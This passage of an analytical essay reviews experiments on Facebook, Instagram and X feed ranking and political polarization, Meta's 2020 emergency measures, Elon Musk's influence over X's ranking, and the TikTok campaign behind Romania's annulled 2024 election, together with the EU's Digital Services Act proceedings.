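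In the best-known experiment, Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and their colleagues randomly gave some users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, while the others kept the ranked one. The participants were American adults who had accepted an invitation at the top of their Facebook or Instagram feed. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and participants answered surveys before and after the election.

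The chronological feed made Facebook less absorbing. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). That is a difference of about a fifth between the two groups. The chronological feed also changed what people saw on Facebook:

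| Share of the Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | about 15.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | about 4.4% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | about 1.8% |
| Posts from politically like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |

People with the chronological feed saw more politics but much less incivility. The drop in incivility fits the parties' complaints, since a system that rewards comments should favour arguments. However, removing the ranking also exposed people to a good deal more untrustworthy content.

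Over the three months, none of this significantly changed affective polarization, which is the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the opposing one. There was also no significant change in political knowledge, turnout or how far apart people were on issues.

### Reshares, like-minded sources and leaving Facebook

Another experiment in the project removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds for three months. Political news fell by more than half as a share of their feeds, and they saw about 31% less content from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about the news at the end, because reliable reporting spreads through reshares too. Polarization again did not change significantly.

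Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether hearing mostly from their own side makes people more extreme. They studied 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. For about half of them, the feed pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, which cut such posts from 53.7% to 36.2% of what they saw. Most of the posts that replaced them came from politically neutral sources, and these users became more likely to react to or comment on the like-minded posts that remained.

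The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but not smaller ones. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, tested what happens when people stop using the platforms altogether. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, paid 27% of them $150 to deactivate their account for the six weeks before the election, and paid the others $25 to do so for one week. People who stayed off Facebook longer signed fewer petitions and posted less about politics online. They also knew less about recent news, though they may have believed slightly less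 misinformation.

Among people who spent five extra weeks away from Facebook, affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they tested. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.02 standard deviations a year since 1978, so if the estimate is right, the five weeks reversed about a year and a half of that growth. An effect that is hard to detect in one experiment could still matter if it built up over time.

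The effects may have been weak because politics is a small part of what most people see on Facebook, and because they also hear about elections from television and friends. The interventions may also have been too broad. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a later experiment on X that changed how many posts expressing hostility between parties people saw. This did change affective polarization, and seeing fewer such posts made people less angry while they used the feed.

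### The emergency measures

Around the 2020 election, Meta also made 63 temporary changes to the feed, known as "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the chronological feed study had not reported these changes, even though the changes altered the ranked feed it used for comparison.

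Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the months after the election. The original study had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole drop and affected only the ranked feed, then the normal ranked feed would have contained about 3.4% untrustworthy content instead of 2.6%. That would be only 22% less than in the chronological feed.

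The true figure is probably between 22% and 41%. The drop began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment, and the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently. Some measures may have started to work earlier, though. Iyer describes another study from the project, which found that views of the most widely shared misinformation fell to nearly zero in the two weeks before the election.

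The original authors responded with a letter in *Science*, according to Courthouse News. They had already written in their paper that the results might have been different if they had used another ranking system as the comparison. That general warning was fair, but it left out that the ranking had changed during the experiment. Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Outsiders still don't know exactly when most of the 63 changes began or what each one did, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*.

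The dispute is mainly about misinformation, but it also affects the finding on attitudes. For part of the study, participants who kept the ranked feed saw an unusually restrained version of it. Switching from the normal version to a chronological feed might have had a larger effect on attitudes.

### Why the experiments could not detect parties adapting

Even without the emergency measures, these experiments could not have tested the Polish party's claim, because they changed the feeds of too few users to give parties a reason to rewrite their posts. The like-minded study, for example, changed the feeds of about 11,700 of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the US. Both groups in each feed experiment were therefore reading posts that parties had written for the ranked feed.

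Suppose a party used to attack its opponents in 50% of its posts and, after 2018, does so in 80%. A chronological feed shows someone the party's posts in the order they were published, so 80% of the ones they see are attacks. A ranked feed pushes attacks higher, so for someone with that feed the share is 90%. An experiment that compares the two people finds a difference of 10 percentage points. It misses the 30-point increase that the party's adaptation caused for both of them.

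The same point can be written as a formula. Let a person's hostility toward the other party be

hostility = a + bR + cS,

where R is 1 if that person has a ranked feed and 0 if not, and S is the share of all users who have one. The experiments estimate b, the effect of a person's own feed. They can't estimate c, the effect of parties and publishers adapting to everyone's feeds, because S is almost exactly 1 for both groups and cancels out when researchers compare them. Friends cause a similar problem, since people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends who had been reading ranked ones.

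Allcott and colleagues note that if many people left Facebook at once, it could change how people get information and what media outlets cover, which their experiment could not measure.

To measure how parties adapt, researchers would need to change the feed for whole countries, ideally chosen at random, and compare what parties post in each. Only the platform could run such a test. With few countries, a single scandal or election could also obscure the result.

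Three months of a different feed could not undo years of earlier use. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports a study of X that found unequal effects from switching a ranked feed on and switching it off.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that the feed's ranking was not quickly making individual readers much more polarized in late 2020. They provide almost no evidence about whether the ranking changed the parties, and the main evidence on that question is still the parties' own accounts.

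### Who could change the incentive

If those accounts are accurate, the feed influenced the parties through people who watched which posts did well and wrote more like them. The parties still decided what to post. Like a hotelier who copies the ferry company's price changes, they could stop adapting to the feed at any time, though they would probably lose some of their audience. Changing a policy position to suit the feed is closer to a spillover of control, because those positions may determine what a party does in government. But Facebook did not choose the positions or want the parties to change them, and the documents contain no details of which policies changed.

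Facebook controlled the incentive and was slow to change it. In April 2019, one of its data scientists proposed limiting posts that had been reshared far beyond the original author's friends and followers. A year later, the company removed the boost for posts likely to spread through chains of reshares, but only for political and health content. Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader change but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. By then, the 2018 ranking had been in use for more than three and a half years. Carlsmith thought this kind of commercial pressure could weaken people's response to misaligned AI.

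Facebook could also act quickly when it wanted to, as with its emergency measures in 2020. It later withdrew them, and some employees said it did so for the sake of growth, according to a book that Bagchi and colleagues cite.

Meta began showing people less political content in February 2021, extended the policy worldwide by July 2022 and reversed it in January 2025, according to *Meta's Political Content Reduction Policy and Italian Parliamentarians' Facebook Visibility* (Giglietto, 2026). *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) found that reactions to posts by 40 US news organisations fell substantially between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to sports, entertainment and retail pages did not.

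However, Zaman and colleagues estimate that the 2021 change led pages to publish only about 0.5% fewer political posts. Publishers may adapt more readily when the feed rewards them than when it hides their posts, or they may have adapted less in 2018 than they told Facebook.

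## X's feed algorithm and users' political views

In the summer of 2023, researchers paid nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one ended up with somewhat more conservative views on several issues than those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the other way did not become measurably more liberal.

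The 2020 Facebook experiments only took the ranked feed away from people who were used to it, so they could not have found this difference.

### The experiment

X lets users choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab, which includes posts from accounts they don't follow, and a chronological "Following" tab. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used these two tabs to run an experiment without the company's cooperation, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited people through the polling firm YouGov and accepted only those who used X at least several times a month.

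In July 2023, 6,043 people completed a first survey, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds. By late September, 4,965 had completed a second survey, for which they earned $2.50 if they had kept to their assigned feed. About 85% said they had used it always or most of the time. Some participants also ran a browser extension that recorded their feed setting, and 89% of them were on the assigned feed. The dropout rate was about 22% for both feeds. It was slightly higher among people who had to change feeds, but the researchers concluded that this could not explain their results.

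Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default. The researchers therefore ran two comparisons. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic one and 626 stayed. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological one and 1,918 stayed.

| Difference from people who stayed, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on (95% confidence interval) | Algorithm switched off |
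|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |

The intervals are wide, so the effect on how users prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime could be anywhere from less than one point to almost nine. Switching the algorithm off produced no statistically significant changes.

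Neither switch had a detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarization. An independent who moved to the algorithmic feed might have started to care more about immigration, but he would probably still have called himself an independent and felt the same about Democrats. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to change much in seven weeks. Republicans and independents seem to account for the changes in opinion, with Democrats' views hardly moving, but the sample is too small to be sure.

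### How the feed changed whom people follow

X's ranking in 2023 worked much like Facebook's. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the software collected about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user did not follow. A predicted reply was worth 13.5 points, a repost 1 point and a like half a point, whatever the post was about.

The browser extension saved the first 100 posts that each person would see in either feed, and the researchers used a language model to label them:

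| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Both feeds contained about twice as much liberal content as conservative content, perhaps because 46% of the participants were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans. The algorithm shifted the balance slightly towards conservatives and promoted activists on both sides. Its largest political change was removing more than half of the posts from news organisations.

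Some people then followed accounts that the algorithm had shown them. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The gap of 3.7 points (confidence interval 0.5 to 7.0) amounts to about ten people, since the group that switched had only 270. Conservative activists gained followers, but liberal accounts did not, even though the algorithm had promoted liberal activists too.

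Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in the chronological feed. Suppose a woman follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day, so her chronological feed has 100 new posts daily. While using the algorithmic feed, she comes across five activists who each post ten times a day, and she follows them. If she returns to the chronological feed, a third of its posts will be from activists she found through the algorithm.

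Gauthier and colleagues found signs of this in the extension data. They looked at what people who had switched to the algorithmic feed would have seen in their chronological feed at the end of the experiment. Conservative accounts' share of the posts was 9.0 points higher than for people who had never switched, with a confidence interval of 2.6 to 15.5. The two groups had not differed in this way before the experiment.

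### Why switching off reveals little about switching on

Let a person's score on some political question be

score = a + bR + dH,

where R is 1 if the person has the ranked feed now, and H is 1 if they have ever used it long enough to change whom they follow. Someone who switches the ranked feed on for the first time goes from R = 0 and H = 0 to R = 1 and H = 1, so their score changes by b + d. Someone who switches it off goes from R = 1 to R = 0, but H stays at 1, so their score changes by −b.

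If b is zero and d is five points, the first experiment shows an effect of five points and the second shows none. The second would also show none if the ranked feed had never influenced anyone, so a null result from switching a feed off doesn't show whether switching it on had an effect. For the same reason, the Facebook experiments can't rule out that the feed had already changed people's politics in a lasting way, though this isn't evidence that it did.

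The difference in size between the effects of switching X's algorithm on and switching it off is unlikely to be due to chance. On an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while the estimate for switching it off was +0.02. If the effects were equal and opposite, the two estimates would add up to roughly zero, but they add up to 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05.

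However, the two results come from different kinds of people. The chronological feed isn't the default, so its users had chosen it. On average, they were older and better educated than the others, and used X more for news. Reweighting the data to make the two groups alike on these traits did not change the results. But people who choose the chronological feed may also care more about controlling what they see, which could make them react differently to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out. Some of these people had probably used the default feed before, in which case the experiment would miss any effect that feed had already had on them.

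To test persistence directly, researchers would have to move people onto the algorithmic feed, return half of them to the chronological one after some weeks and survey everyone again later. Nobody in this experiment went through both changes, so although the data show that the new accounts would stay in people's feeds, they don't show how long the new opinions last.

### How strong the evidence is

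The main results come from the 24% of participants who started on the chronological feed. Two of the three political differences have p-values of about 0.02, so a gap this large would appear about 2% of the time if the feed had no effect. That would be weak evidence if the researchers had picked those questions from a long list. The combined index is more convincing because it includes all the questions about policy and current events, and its p-value is 0.004.

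An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small, and the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources was barely precise enough to rule out an effect of that size. The outcomes are survey answers, and someone who becomes more critical of Zelensky won't necessarily vote differently.

The effect might run in a different direction in another country or year. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever gets the most engagement, which in this case happened to be more conservative. He thinks the change in attitudes may be a by-product of competition for attention.

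I think the study is fairly good evidence that X's feed in 2023 moved some people's views on current events, but much weaker evidence about the size of the effect or about X today. Those views could also influence people who don't use X. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, pointed out in the same article that journalists and politicians are very active on X and carry its content into news coverage and parliamentary debates.

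### Moving hostile posts up or down

Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds that differed in many ways. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reranked only one kind of post. *Science* published their experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

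The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who installed a browser extension in the summer of 2024. Each time they opened X's algorithmic feed, a language model checked the political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. It flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. The flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

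After three days without changes, the extension rearranged some people's feeds for a week. For one group, it pushed flagged posts far down the feed, and people saw 91% fewer of them than their control group did. For another group, it added flagged posts, and people saw 23% more. Afterwards, everyone rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer flagged posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the growth in hostility between American parties.

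So affective polarization can change within a week, although neither switch in the 2023 experiment changed it measurably. The two findings are compatible because the 2024 experiment removed nearly all of one kind of hostile post, while switching between X's two feeds adds and removes many kinds of content, whose effects could partly cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues also surveyed people only a day after their experiment ended, so it is unclear whether the change lasted.

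Their results also mean that b in the formula isn't always zero, because removing certain posts changed how participants felt even though they were already using the algorithmic feed. The posts people see now matter, as well as the accounts they followed in the past. Neither change significantly affected how much time people spent on X or how often they shared posts, so X could probably show fewer hostile posts without losing much business.

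### Elon Musk's own posts

Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022, endorsed Trump for president on 13 July 2024, shortly after an attempt to assassinate Trump. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared how engagement changed after that date for Musk's posts and for those of other prominent political accounts, including Tucker Carlson's and Kamala Harris's. Views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, reposts by 238% and likes by 186%. For the other accounts, views rose by 57%, reposts by 152% and likes by 130%.

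Relative to the other accounts, Musk's views grew by about half and his likes by about a quarter. This could have happened because X began showing his posts to more people who weren't especially interested in them, or because curious people went to read what he was saying. Musk, a billionaire with 200 million followers, had endorsed a candidate just after an assassination attempt, which would attract attention even if nobody changed the software. The existing software may then have added to that attention, because *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, which used 120 test accounts during the 2024 campaign, found that X's recommendations favoured a few very popular users.

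Graham and Andrejevic say that nobody can be sure of the cause without access to X's systems. They suspect that Musk intervened, partly because he had reportedly done so before. In early 2023, after his Super Bowl post got less attention than a similar one by President Biden, he reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his posts. Musk seemed to confirm this by posting a picture of one woman, labelled "Elon's tweets", force-feeding another, labelled "Twitter".

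This earlier episode is better evidence of an owner using the ranking for himself. But it concerned the reach of his own posts, and the reports don't say he wanted to promote a party.

### Changes to the ranking since 2023

X has changed its feed algorithm since the 2023 experiment. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used code that X had published to trace how the ranking worked. The 2023 versions boosted posts by users with a blue checkmark, which anyone could buy through a subscription. They multiplied such a post's score by four for the author's followers and by two for everyone else. If conservatives were more likely to buy a checkmark, the subscription could have tilted the feed towards them without any rule about politics. Gauthier and colleagues did not test this explanation.

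By the 2025 version, X had removed or disconnected these multipliers, but a model that predicts engagement still took the author's checkmark into account. Outsiders could not tell from the code how much difference the checkmark made, because X had not included the model. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such gaps, where the software depended on something X had not published. They also found that Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI, could label posts as left, right or neutral. The published code did not use these labels for ranking, but outsiders can't check what unpublished parts of X do with them.

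In January 2026, X published a version of its feed algorithm's code that ranks posts with a model based on Grok's design, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that this makes favouritism harder to find. He says earlier code openly showed a preference for Musk's posts, whereas any preference in the new system would be inside the trained model. An auditor who read all the code would therefore still not know whether the model favours Musk.

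X also adjusts the ranking often. In July 2026 it gave more weight to posts from people who follow each other (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*), and in October Musk announced two more changes (Tom's Guide, *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*). No experiment like the one in 2023 has tested whether the current feed still shifts opinions, or in which direction.

Musk promised in July 2026 to publish all of X's code after a security review and to let outsiders check that it is the code X runs (TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026)). Even a successful check would not necessarily show what the ranking favours, because the gaps Bekavac and Mayer found include trained models and settings as well as code.

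### The algorithm's influence or the owner's?

Some of the conservative tilt probably had nothing to do with Musk. Graham cites a study from before Musk bought the company, which found that Twitter's algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. The 2023 experiment also took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump. A program that rewards replies could favour conservative activists simply because their posts get more replies.

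But Musk can change what the program rewards. He could have left the tilt alone, removed it or made it stronger. Once an owner knows about a tilt, keeping it is also a choice. The software influences people's views without having any political aim, but its owner can decide whether that influence continues and perhaps whom it helps.

This is closer to a spillover of control than anything in the Facebook case, where politicians adapted to an incentive that the company had created for other reasons. The owner of X can try to change opinions about a war or a criminal investigation, which are matters for governments and courts. However, the measured effect was small and did not extend to party loyalties, and voters could still get news elsewhere. Nobody has shown that Musk used the ranking to change an election result. He also gave more than $100 million to a group campaigning for Trump, which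 a rich person can do without controlling a feed algorithm.

Users can leave the algorithmic feed at any time, but to undo its effects they would also have to unfollow the accounts they found through it. Regulators have been slower to act. The European Commission began investigating X in December 2023 and extended its examination of the recommender system in January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading checkmarks, poor advertising records and restrictions on researchers' access to data. Bekavac and Mayer note that the decision did not concern ranking. If the Commission eventually makes X change its ranking, people will still be following the accounts that the old ranking recommended.

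## TikTok and Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote. Polls three weeks earlier had put him below 1%. On 6 December, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, partly because intelligence documents alleged that a covert campaign had exploited the algorithms of social media platforms, mainly TikTok, to promote him.

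There is good evidence that people organised and paid for some of his popularity on TikTok. Nobody knows how many votes it won him.

### The vote and the rerun

According to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), Georgescu polled at 6.2% from 15 to 20 November and at 10.6% on 20 and 21 November. He told the electoral authority that he had spent nothing. He campaigned almost entirely online, mostly on TikTok, which has nearly 9 million users in a country of 19 million, according to *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025) by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online.

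Two rival candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the first round. The court ordered a recount, confirmed the result on 2 December and kept the run-off on 8 December. On 4 December, Romania's president declassified notes from the intelligence agencies and the interior ministry. On 6 December the court annulled the whole election on its own initiative. Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off, according to International IDEA's *Romania* (2024).

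Romania voted again in May 2025, after the authorities barred Georgescu from standing. George Simion, who leads the nationalist party AUR, won the first round (Euronews (2025)). Nicușor Dan, a pro-European candidate, won the presidency.

### How a few accounts can start a trend

TikTok's "For You" feed favours videos that get likes, comments and shares, according to BROD (2025), a Bulgarian and Romanian research group. The software counts these as a sign of popularity unless it detects that the accounts behind them are working together.

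Suppose a platform shows each new video to 500 people, and then to 5,000 if at least 5% of viewers respond. If 3% of ordinary viewers respond, the video gets 15 responses and spreads no further. But if 11 organised accounts also watch it and comment, the response rate passes 5% and the platform shows the video to 5,000 people.

| Ordinary viewers | Their responses | Organised accounts needed to pass 5% |
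|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 | 11 |
| 5,000 | 150 | 106 |
| 50,000 | 1,500 | 1,053 |

If n is the number of ordinary viewers, q the share of them who respond and t the threshold, the number of organised accounts needed is

n(t − q) / (1 − t).

Faking popularity therefore takes few organised accounts at first but many later. With 5 million ordinary viewers, this video would need about 105,000 of them. The campaign does much better if the early boost reaches people who really like the video, because once 5% of ordinary viewers respond, the video needs no more help. Since organised accounts can start a video's spread and real interest can then bring in most of its audience, it is hard to say afterwards whether its popularity was genuine.

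Some of Georgescu's supporters coordinated on the messaging app Telegram. The Romanian Intelligence Service described a channel that gave subscribers instructions on which videos, hashtags and emoji to post, and how to alter a copied clip so that TikTok would treat it as original. Organisers also asked people to praise Georgescu in the comments under popular posts, including those of rival candidates, where users who weren't looking for him would see his name.

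More than 100 influencers, with about 8 million followers in total, helped Georgescu without knowing it. They accepted money to post videos that encouraged voting and described an ideal president without naming one. Organised accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. The influencers earned about €78 per 20,000 followers, so one video from each of them would have cost only about €31,000.

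### Evidence of a campaign

The strongest evidence is about money. TikTok confirmed to the Romanian authorities that one user, a programmer called Bogdan Peșchir, had paid $381,000 in the month before the vote to accounts that promoted Georgescu. Some influencers also confirmed that they had taken money, and most of their videos were not labelled as paid. Prosecutors later charged Peșchir with 265 counts of voter bribery worth $879,000, according to the investigative outlet VSquare. They charged Georgescu with six offences, none over the TikTok campaign.

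The evidence for a huge coordinated network is weaker. The intelligence service wrote that 25,000 accounts promoting Georgescu became very active two weeks before the vote. Each had its own internet address, which the service interpreted as an attempt to hide the network. However, 25,000 real supporters using their own phones would look much the same. TikTok gave the service far smaller figures. It found 83 accounts that used the campaign's string of emoji, and they had left 2,912 comments, almost a quarter of them from Georgescu's official account.

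Another declassified document partly contradicts the first. In its *Information Note*, the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs said it had found no artificial amplification campaign on TikTok up to 24 November, and that views surged into the hundreds of millions only after 25 November. By then people had voted, and many were probably looking up the man who had just won. The ministry did find signs of fake accounts in the comments under the influencers' videos, so it may have meant only that nobody was inflating view counts.

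TikTok's removals show that fake accounts targeted Romanian voters. Euronews (2024) reported that the company had removed 66,000 fake accounts aimed at Romanians since September. TikTok later acted against a network of 27,199 fake accounts that mostly posted comments. But this network mainly promoted AUR and supported Georgescu only "to a lesser extent", and TikTok moderated its comments between December 2024 and January 2025, after the vote. The number of accounts removed also doesn't show how many people saw what they posted.

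In February 2026, the House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* announced a report based on internal documents from technology companies. According to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*, the documents included TikTok's statement that it had seen no evidence of the 25,000-account network. The statement is consistent with the removals, because a network that mainly promoted another party is different from the one the intelligence service described.

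Outside researchers have been able to add little. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) points out that journalists could study TikTok only from outside, and that the intelligence agencies did not explain clearly how they had investigated it. Before the 2025 rerun, the campaign group Global Witness tested TikTok and accused it of prioritising far-right content. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* counted 323 accounts that impersonated candidates or parties in the five weeks before the rerun. These findings can't establish what the feed did in November 2024, especially since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits of the platform are hard to reproduce and quickly go out of date.

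None of this measures the campaign's effect on votes. VIGINUM acknowledges that a candidate's prominence online is not enough to explain why people voted for him. Experiments on X suggest that a feed can change some opinions, but none tested anything like this campaign. To estimate the effect, researchers would need TikTok's records of who saw the videos and a way to compare the votes of people who saw many of them with the votes of similar people who saw few.

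### Other reasons for Georgescu's lead

Many people may have voted for Georgescu because they disliked the governing parties. Septimius Parvu, of the Romanian think tank Expert Forum, takes this view in Swissinfo's *What Romania’s election turmoil reveals about TikTok’s political influence*, though he says it is unclear why Georgescu benefited rather than someone else. Simion, another far-right candidate, led in the rerun without Georgescu in the race, which fits this explanation. However, the annulment may have angered some voters into supporting Simion, and fake accounts were still active.

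Undeclared spending is another possible cause. Georgescu's TikTok campaign probably cost millions of euros, although he declared spending nothing. Money can buy attention without a recommender system, but TikTok's system may have increased the effect of the spending by showing the paid posts to people whom nobody had paid to reach.

Critics of the annulment also cite reports, including in Brussels Signal (2026) and Truthdig's *Romanian Election Undone by TikTok*, that a rival Romanian party paid for the influencer videos. The videos did not name a candidate, so a party could have paid for them to help itself, and Georgescu's supporters could then have used the comments to promote him.

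Some of the offers to influencers came from abroad. A company calling itself South African offered €1,000 for a video, and Le Monde traced it to the Polish branch of a firm that markets online casinos. VIGINUM found technical links between these companies and a Ukrainian advertising agency. This is evidence of foreign involvement, but it doesn't identify a government. According to OSW (2024), a Polish research institute, the intelligence agencies suspected a "state actor" and pointed indirectly to Russia. Russia denied interfering. Parvu has no doubt that Russia interfered, but says that illegal support also came from within Romania and that nobody yet knows how much each contributed.

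### TikTok's duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission is investigating whether TikTok did enough to prevent manipulation. The Digital Services Act, an EU law adopted in 2022, requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services and take steps to reduce them. As Goanta and colleagues explain, the Act doesn't define the term precisely but lists four kinds of risk:

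- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections or public security
- harm to public health or people's physical and mental well-being, and effects related to gender-based violence

A platform has to consider how its recommender system, moderation and advertising might contribute to these risks, and how people might manipulate the service.

The Commission can decide the case without knowing how many Romanians TikTok influenced. A platform could be in breach if it knows that organised comments can push a hashtag into its trends but assigns nobody to watch for this before an election, even if the comments changed no votes. A platform that took reasonable precautions might still comply if a campaign got past them.

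On 5 December 2024, the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data about election risks (European Interest, *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts*). It opened its case on 17 December (European Commission, 2024, *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*). The investigation covers manipulation of the recommender system and TikTok's policies on political advertising. Nearly two years later, it had produced no finding. In October 2026, Hodea reported in *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* that the Commission was also studying elections in other countries and that TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

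A separate case against TikTok has moved faster. On 6 November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that the "For You" feed breaches the Act by leading people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, for example about body image (EUalive's *EU accuses TikTok of pushing users into harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The Commission wants TikTok to rely less on viewing time when ranking videos, but this change would not necessarily stop a campaign based on organised comments. TikTok can still respond, and the Commission has not yet fined it under the Act.

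The Act also gives approved researchers a right to request data about systemic risks, which might eventually help answer the question about votes. But researchers have to specify the data they want without knowing what TikTok holds. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached its duties to give researchers access to data.

### Did the court protect the vote?

Dobrescu (2025) reports in *Annulment of the electoral process* that the court found hidden online promotion had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage. Materials promoting him lacked the labels that Romanian law requires, and he declared zero spending, which did not match the intelligence notes. Such rules protect nobody if a candidate can break them and keep the result. Waiting for proof could also have meant removing a president already in office.

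The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) supports part of this reasoning. The Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, accepted that online campaigning and foreign influence can justify an annulment, and that requiring proof that the result changed would be too strict. It did not judge the Romanian decision itself.

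It also set conditions that the Romanian court struggled to meet. Annulment should be a last resort, and the irregularities must raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. A court that acts on its own initiative has to show what evidence it used and why it believes the irregularities may have affected the outcome. The Romanian court relied on notes from the intelligence agencies, and Dobrescu's summary of the court's reasons includes no estimate of the effect on votes. The court had confirmed the result four days before annulling it, and the deadline for complaints had passed, according to PISM (2024), another Polish research institute.

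The court had better grounds for objecting to Georgescu's campaign finances than for concluding that an algorithm had distorted the result. But punishing a candidate for hidden spending does not necessarily require cancelling everyone's vote. Georgescu's 2 million votes were 23% of the total, so the court discarded roughly nine million votes, most of them for other candidates. Parvu called the annulment a "nuclear decision" and thinks it damaged Romanians' trust in elections.

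### The effect of the state's response

The largest effect on Romania's institutions came from the state's response. It is unclear whether TikTok changed who won the first round, but the court cancelled the election and delayed the choice of a president by five months. The authorities then kept the first-round winner off the new ballot.

If the TikTok campaign did win Georgescu the first round, its organisers came close to helping choose a head of state, which would have been a spillover of control. They would have gained that influence through TikTok's software, even if TikTok did not support their aims. The court prevented this by annulling the election, so the decision stayed with Romanian institutions and, in May, with voters.

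A much milder response had already failed. On 20 November, Romania's electoral bureau ordered the removal of unlabelled posts promoting Georgescu. TikTok said two days later that it had blocked them in Romania, but the Romanian Intelligence Service found that people there could still see such content on election day.

The annulment did not end the use of these methods. Parvu says other parties have started copying them, and that more parties now campaign on TikTok without always obeying the law.

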